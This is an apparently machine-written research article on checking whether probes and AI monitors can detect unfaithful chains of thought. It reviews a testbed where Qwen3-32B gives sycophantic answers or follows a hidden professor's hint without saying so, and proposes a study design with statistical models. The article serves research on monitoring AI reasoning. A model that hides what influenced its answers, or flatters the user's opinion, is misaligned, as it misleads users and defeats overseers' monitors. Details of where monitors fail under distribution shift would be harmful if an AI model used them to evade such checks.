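Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a testbed of nine tasks that involve analysing chains of thought, such as predicting whether a model is about to stop reasoning. They tested each method on data similar to its training data and on data from another domain. The methods include three kinds of probe, GPT-5.2 as a reader, and TF-IDF, a classifier that uses only word frequencies and gives less weight to words that appear in most texts. For most tasks, the score is the share of positive cases a method classifies correctly multiplied by the share of negative cases it classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.25.

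Two of the tasks come close to detecting hidden influence. In one, Qwen3-32B judges whether the person who posted a Reddit anecdote was in the wrong, after the user gives an opinion. The researchers ran each anecdote 50 times with the user's opinion and 50 times without, and labelled answers as sycophantic where the opinion reliably shifted them. On familiar data, a linear probe scored 0.809 and the best GPT-5.2 monitor 0.825. When the question changed to whether a comment was sarcastic, both fell to about chance, and TF-IDF lost the least. The AUROCs fell less, so much of the loss came from thresholds that no longer fitted.

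Low confidence is a serious alternative explanation for the detectors' performance. A baseline that used only the model's uncertainty about its answer reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm data, competitive with the best methods.

The other task is to detect whether a Stanford professor's hint influenced the answer. The hint always points to the correct option, because GPT-5.2 had reached AUROCs above 0.96 when hints could be wrong, probably by checking the answers. On shifted data, TF-IDF, which uses word frequencies, fell from 0.65 to 0.40, and GPT-5.2 without examples fell from 0.77 to 0.46. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did best at 0.67, whereas word frequencies had transferred best on the first task. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the ICML 2026 paper on the testbed, concludes that no method dominates and that results on familiar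 data often reflect shortcuts in the data set.

The hint task may contain a shortcut of its own. A chain is labelled as following the hint only if the hint shifted answers to that question by more than 25 percentage points, and as independent only if the shift was at most 2 points. Ivanova and colleagues describe the training questions inconsistently, but by one account they came from four exams. The hint shifted answers by an average of 41 points on GPQA and 58 on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, but by at most 2 points on MMLU and ARC. If the training questions came from these four exams, a classifier could separate the labels fairly well by recognising the exam. However, the attention probe also succeeded on everyday physics questions, which suggests that it learned something more general.

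### Whether a second sample gives the same probe

Before comparing a probe with other measures, researchers should check that a different training sample would produce a similar probe. Said, Oguntade and colleagues did this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026). They split the topics of their example messages into two halves and computed a direction from each half by averaging the differences in activations between pleased and annoyed messages on the same topic. They repeated this for 100 splits and averaged the cosine similarity between the two directions.

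Across four models, this split-half agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 for English but only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. For the model with the lowest agreement, a classifier at the same layer still identified the sentiment of new Yoruba messages 62.5% of the time. A probe can therefore perform better than chance on held-out cases even if another sample would have produced a quite different direction.

High agreement can also mislead. At one layer of AfroLlama, a model for African languages, the Yoruba directions agreed at 0.943, but the sentiment direction was almost identical to a direction for sentence length (0.997), so it mostly measured length. Said and colleagues therefore excluded layers where the two directions overlapped by 0.15 or more, and chose the layer using different topics from those used to measure agreement.

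For an unfaithfulness probe, the halves should contain different questions. Researchers should also compare the two probes' scores on a common test set, because probes with different directions can still rank explanations alike. If the scores correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of a probe trained on both halves:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.60 would give 0.75. The formula assumes that the full probe is roughly an average of the two half-sized ones, which is reasonable for a direction computed by subtracting one average from another but less so for other probes.

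Small samples make this check hard to pass. Angdembay and colleagues had 26 unfaithful chains among Llama's correct answers, so each half would contain 13. Extra faithful examples might help. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that with only one to ten positive examples, training on hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of an equal number raised the average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The gain nearly disappeared with 50 to 150 positives.

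### What earlier matrices teach

Researchers have built multitrait-multimethod matrices for other properties of language models. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two personality questionnaires. To create variation, they used 1,250 prompts per model, combining 50 short biographies with five ways to introduce a question and five ways to present the answer scale. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated 0.90 on average for GPT-4o and about zero for the Llama 2 models without instruction tuning.

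Serapio-García and colleagues also required same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait ones by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this test with a difference of 0.28, even though its same-trait correlation was 0.84. Setting such a rule is good practice, but an average can hide a pair of traits that the test doesn't separate. The cutoff also ignores sampling error. For example, a Mixtral model passed at 0.40 and Llama 2-Chat 70B failed at 0.39.

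Serapio-García and colleagues' two methods were also very similar, since both were questionnaires with rating scales. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared a questionnaire with a much less similar method, human ratings of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The questionnaire covered five traits, including caution and wordiness, and was internally consistent, but its scores correlated only 0.09 on average with the human ratings. The drop from 0.90 to 0.09 is in the direction Campbell and Fiske would expect, but it isn't all due to the change of method, because the two studies measured different traits and Contreras compared models while Serapio-García and colleagues compared prompts.

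On one trait, responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated 0.53 with language-model judges but only 0.18 with human raters, although the judges and humans correlated 0.59 with each other. Contreras treats this as suggestive, because 25 models are too few to rule out a single factor behind all three measures. The result is still a reason to be cautious about validating an unfaithfulness probe against a language-model judge, because part of any agreement could come from something language models share.

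Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, used methods that fail in different ways. Models playing a character filled in a personality questionnaire, picked actions in set scenarios and wrote free responses. A fixed key scored the scenarios, so a biased judge could affect only the free responses. Across 75 public figures and fictional characters, scenario choices correlated 0.80 with the questionnaire but 0.57 with ratings by an online community. For free responses, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.52. The community ratings were coarser, which explains some of the gap. The rest may arise because one model produced all three sets of answers.

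Zhang and colleagues report that same-trait agreement was higher than different-trait agreement in 63% to 75% of their comparisons. A pass rate is a fair summary of a whole questionnaire but a poor one for a study of unfaithfulness alone, because most of the failed comparisons could be the ones involving that trait.

A matrix also needs every method to measure every trait. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine measures of model output into traits such as instability and breadth of expression, but each measure changes the prompt in a different way. No method measures two traits, so nobody could tell from these measures whether two scores correlate because of a shared method.

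Xu and colleagues show how much correlations can depend on overall differences between participants. Their matrix had nine symptoms as traits and the five judging protocols as methods. Correlations for the same symptom across protocols averaged 0.738, and correlations between different symptoms within a protocol averaged 0.309. Some interviews probably contained more evidence about every symptom, which would make all the measures rise and fall together. After the researchers subtracted each participant's mean, the same-symptom average fell to 0.620 and the different-symptom average fell to −0.069.

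So most of the apparent relation between symptoms came from differences between participants. The negative value is partly a result of subtracting each person's average, and Xu and colleagues warn against reading much into it. If nine symptoms are unrelated and measured perfectly, this subtraction makes each pair correlate at −1/8 (−0.125), because values above the average must be balanced by values below it.

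### A full study of an unfaithfulness probe

An arXiv search for multitrait-multimethod studies of language models found none that examined an unfaithfulness probe. The design below is one way to run such a study.

The study needs a narrow claim, for example that the probe detects when a hint influenced an answer and the chain of thought doesn't say so. Call this hidden influence. The main rivals are low confidence and faulty reasoning, and three methods measure all three traits:

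| Method | Hidden influence | Low confidence | Faulty reasoning | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes at the end of the chain | Trained on hint-test labels | Trained on the confidence the model states | Trained on errors that another model marked | Detects something that accompanies the training labels |
| Human readers | Rate how much the chain leaves out about why the model gave its answer | Rate how unsure the reasoning seems | Rate how sound the steps are | Trust fluent text |
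| Reruns of the model | Change in the answer when researchers delete the hint but keep the chain | Spread of answers when the model must answer early | Share of new endings, written from the halfway point, that go wrong | Reacts to unnatural text, and misses influence that has already shaped the chain |

The readers shouldn't see the answer key, and nothing they or the reruns produce should go into the probe's training labels.

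For hidden influence, the rerun measure adapts Zaman and Srivastava's direct effect to each chain:

direct effect = p(hinted answer, given the hint and the chain) − p(hinted answer, given the chain alone)

Researchers would first cut the chain's final statement of its answer, then delete the hint. The deletion should have a large effect on the answer if the answer depends on a hint the chain never mentions, and a small effect if the chain openly relies on the professor, because the professor's opinion is still in the text. But if the hint subtly influenced the reasoning, deleting it may change little. Readers could also miss that kind of influence, so researchers have to check whether the two methods agree before using them to judge the probe.

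#### Unit of analysis and centring

Each row of data is one chain of thought. Researchers would sample ten chains for every hinted question, keep the cases where the model ignored the hint, and use questions that don't appear in any training data. They would then subtract the question's average from every score:

centred score = score − average score for that question's ten chains

Subtracting the average across the ten chains removes the effects of topic, difficulty and hint wording, because all ten chains share them. Since the average is taken across chains rather than traits, subtracting it doesn't create the negative correlations that affected the symptoms in Xu and colleagues' study.

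Centring works only where scores and labels vary within a question. A probe that reads the activation just before the chain begins gives all ten chains the same score, so centring would reduce them all to zero. It would do the same to the labels in Ivanova and colleagues' sycophancy task, where an anecdote paired with a given opinion supplies only one of the two labels. Researchers should therefore also report the correlations between question averages. A probe that does well only on those averages could be detecting question difficulty.

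#### Base rates

A correlation with a yes-or-no label depends on how common the label is. In the earlier invented matrix, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponded to a correlation of 0.35 because the reader judged half the explanations unfaithful. If the reader had judged only one in ten unfaithful, the same AUROC would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22. If low confidence is much more common than hidden influence, the probe could seem to track confidence better for this reason alone.

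Graded ratings reduce the problem, and so does a sample in which about half the chains show hidden influence. Researchers could build such a sample by selecting chains by their hint-test labels, but never by the probe's scores. They would need a separate, unselected sample to estimate what fraction of the probe's flags would be correct in use.

#### Sample size

The hardest result to establish is that the probe agrees with another method more about hidden influence than about a rival. Suppose its true correlation with the readers' ratings is 0.35 for hidden influence and 0.25 for low confidence, and the two sets of ratings correlate 0.50. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.94/√n, where n is the number of independent chains. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

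n = (2.8 × 0.94 / 0.10)², or about 690

With two rivals and two comparison methods, the probe has to win four such comparisons. If a good probe had an 80% chance of winning each one and the results were independent, it would win all four only 41% of the time. Raising the chance to 95% per comparison would increase that to 81%, but would require about 1,150 independent chains.

Chains from the same question aren't independent, so the study needs more. With m chains per question, the required number grows by a factor of:

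1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where the intraclass correlation (ICC) describes how similar the chains' contributions to the result are within a question. With ten chains and an ICC of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the study needs about 3,200 chains from 320 questions. That is about two and a half times the size of FaithCoT-Bench. The ICC is a guess, and centring should lower it, so a pilot could reduce the total considerably.

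#### Uncertainty

The intervals also have to account for the grouping of chains. Ivanova and colleagues' sycophancy test set has 1,937 chains from just 55 anecdotes, and treating the chains as independent would make any interval far too narrow. A cluster bootstrap avoids this by drawing whole questions at random with replacement, keeping all ten chains of each, and recalculating the matrix. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each correlation and each difference. Zhang and colleagues resample personas this way, and Desai and colleagues resample model families.

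The bootstrap keeps the probe fixed, so it does not capture variation due to the training sample. To measure that variation, researchers would have to retrain the probe on several separate samples and report how much the matrix changes.

#### Rules set in advance

| What the researchers check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Readers and reruns agree about hidden influence | Interval entirely above 0.20; otherwise the study can't judge the probe |
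| The probe is reproducible | Probes trained on separate halves give scores that correlate at least 0.70 |
| The probe agrees with readers and with reruns about hidden influence | Both intervals entirely above 0.20 |
| It agrees with them less about each rival | Intervals for all four differences entirely above 0 |
| Activations add something to the text | The probe beats a text classifier trained on the same labels, with an interval above 0 |
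| The result survives a change of method | The agreement rules also hold for a new kind of hint and a new set of questions, without retraining |

Other researchers might reasonably choose different numbers, but they should choose the numbers, layer and token before they see any results.

The probe passes only if it meets every rule, so running more tests doesn't make it easier for a bad probe to pass, and the intervals need no correction for multiple tests. The probe fails the comparison with a rival if the interval for the difference lies entirely below 0, and the result is inconclusive if the interval includes 0. Researchers should also report how strongly the three probes' scores correlate, but without setting a pass mark, because most measures fail that comparison.

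### Statistical models for the matrix

These rules compare correlations directly. They don't estimate how much of a score comes from the trait and how much from the method. The correlated-trait correlated-method model attempts this by fitting the earlier trait-method equation to every measure at once. Traits can correlate with other traits and methods with other methods, but traits and methods can't correlate. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* writes the covariances that the model predicts as:

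Σ = Λ_T Ψ_T Λ_T′ + Λ_M Ψ_M Λ_M′ + Θ

Λ_T and Λ_M contain the measures' loadings on the traits and methods, Ψ_T and Ψ_M contain the covariances among traits and among methods, and Θ contains the error variances. Three traits and three methods give 45 variances and covariances, and the model estimates 33 parameters from them.

The model often fails to produce a proper solution even when there appears to be enough data. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, fitted it to 255 matrices of real data and got a proper solution for only 24%. The rest failed to converge or gave impossible values, such as negative variances. For simulated data, the share of proper solutions was 22%. *Estimation problems in the block-diagonal model of the multitrait-multimethod matrix* reports problems in 17 of 18 published matrices.

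A simplified case shows one reason. Suppose every measure has the same trait loading a and method loading b, every pair of traits correlates ρ, and every pair of methods correlates φ. The whole matrix then contains only three different correlations:

same trait, different methods = a² + b²φ

different traits, same method = a²ρ + b²

different traits, different methods = a²ρ + b²φ

There are three equations and four unknowns, so the data can't settle the answer. If the correlations are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10, both of these solutions fit perfectly:

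| | a² | b² | Correlation between traits (ρ) | Correlation between methods (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated traits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Unrelated methods | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0 |

Unfaithfulness is uncorrelated with low confidence in one solution and moderately correlated with it in the other. Real loadings are never exactly equal, which provides some basis for distinguishing the two solutions, but the estimates will be unstable if the loadings are close.

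A common alternative, the correlated-uniqueness model, replaces the method factors with correlated errors among measures that share a method. Marsh and Bailey got proper solutions from it for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. These rates are high partly because the model assumes that different methods are unrelated, so in the example it would always produce the solution with unrelated methods. If probes and readers both responded to fluent text, that shared response would appear as a relation between traits and would also inflate the estimates of how well the measures reflect those traits.

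The suitable model depends on the study's design. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, distinguish interchangeable methods, such as randomly chosen raters, from structurally different ones. They suspected that method factors often vanish because researchers fit a model meant for the other kind of design, and they tested this with simulations. In the study above, the individual readers are interchangeable, but probes, readers and reruns are structurally different from one another.

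Newer approaches may work better, but Marsh et al. illustrate their extended framework on 18,047 cases, more than five times the 3,200 chains here. With a smaller sample, it is safer to base the verdict on the direct comparisons and fit the models afterwards. If the two models give very different correlations between unfaithfulness and low confidence, researchers should report both.
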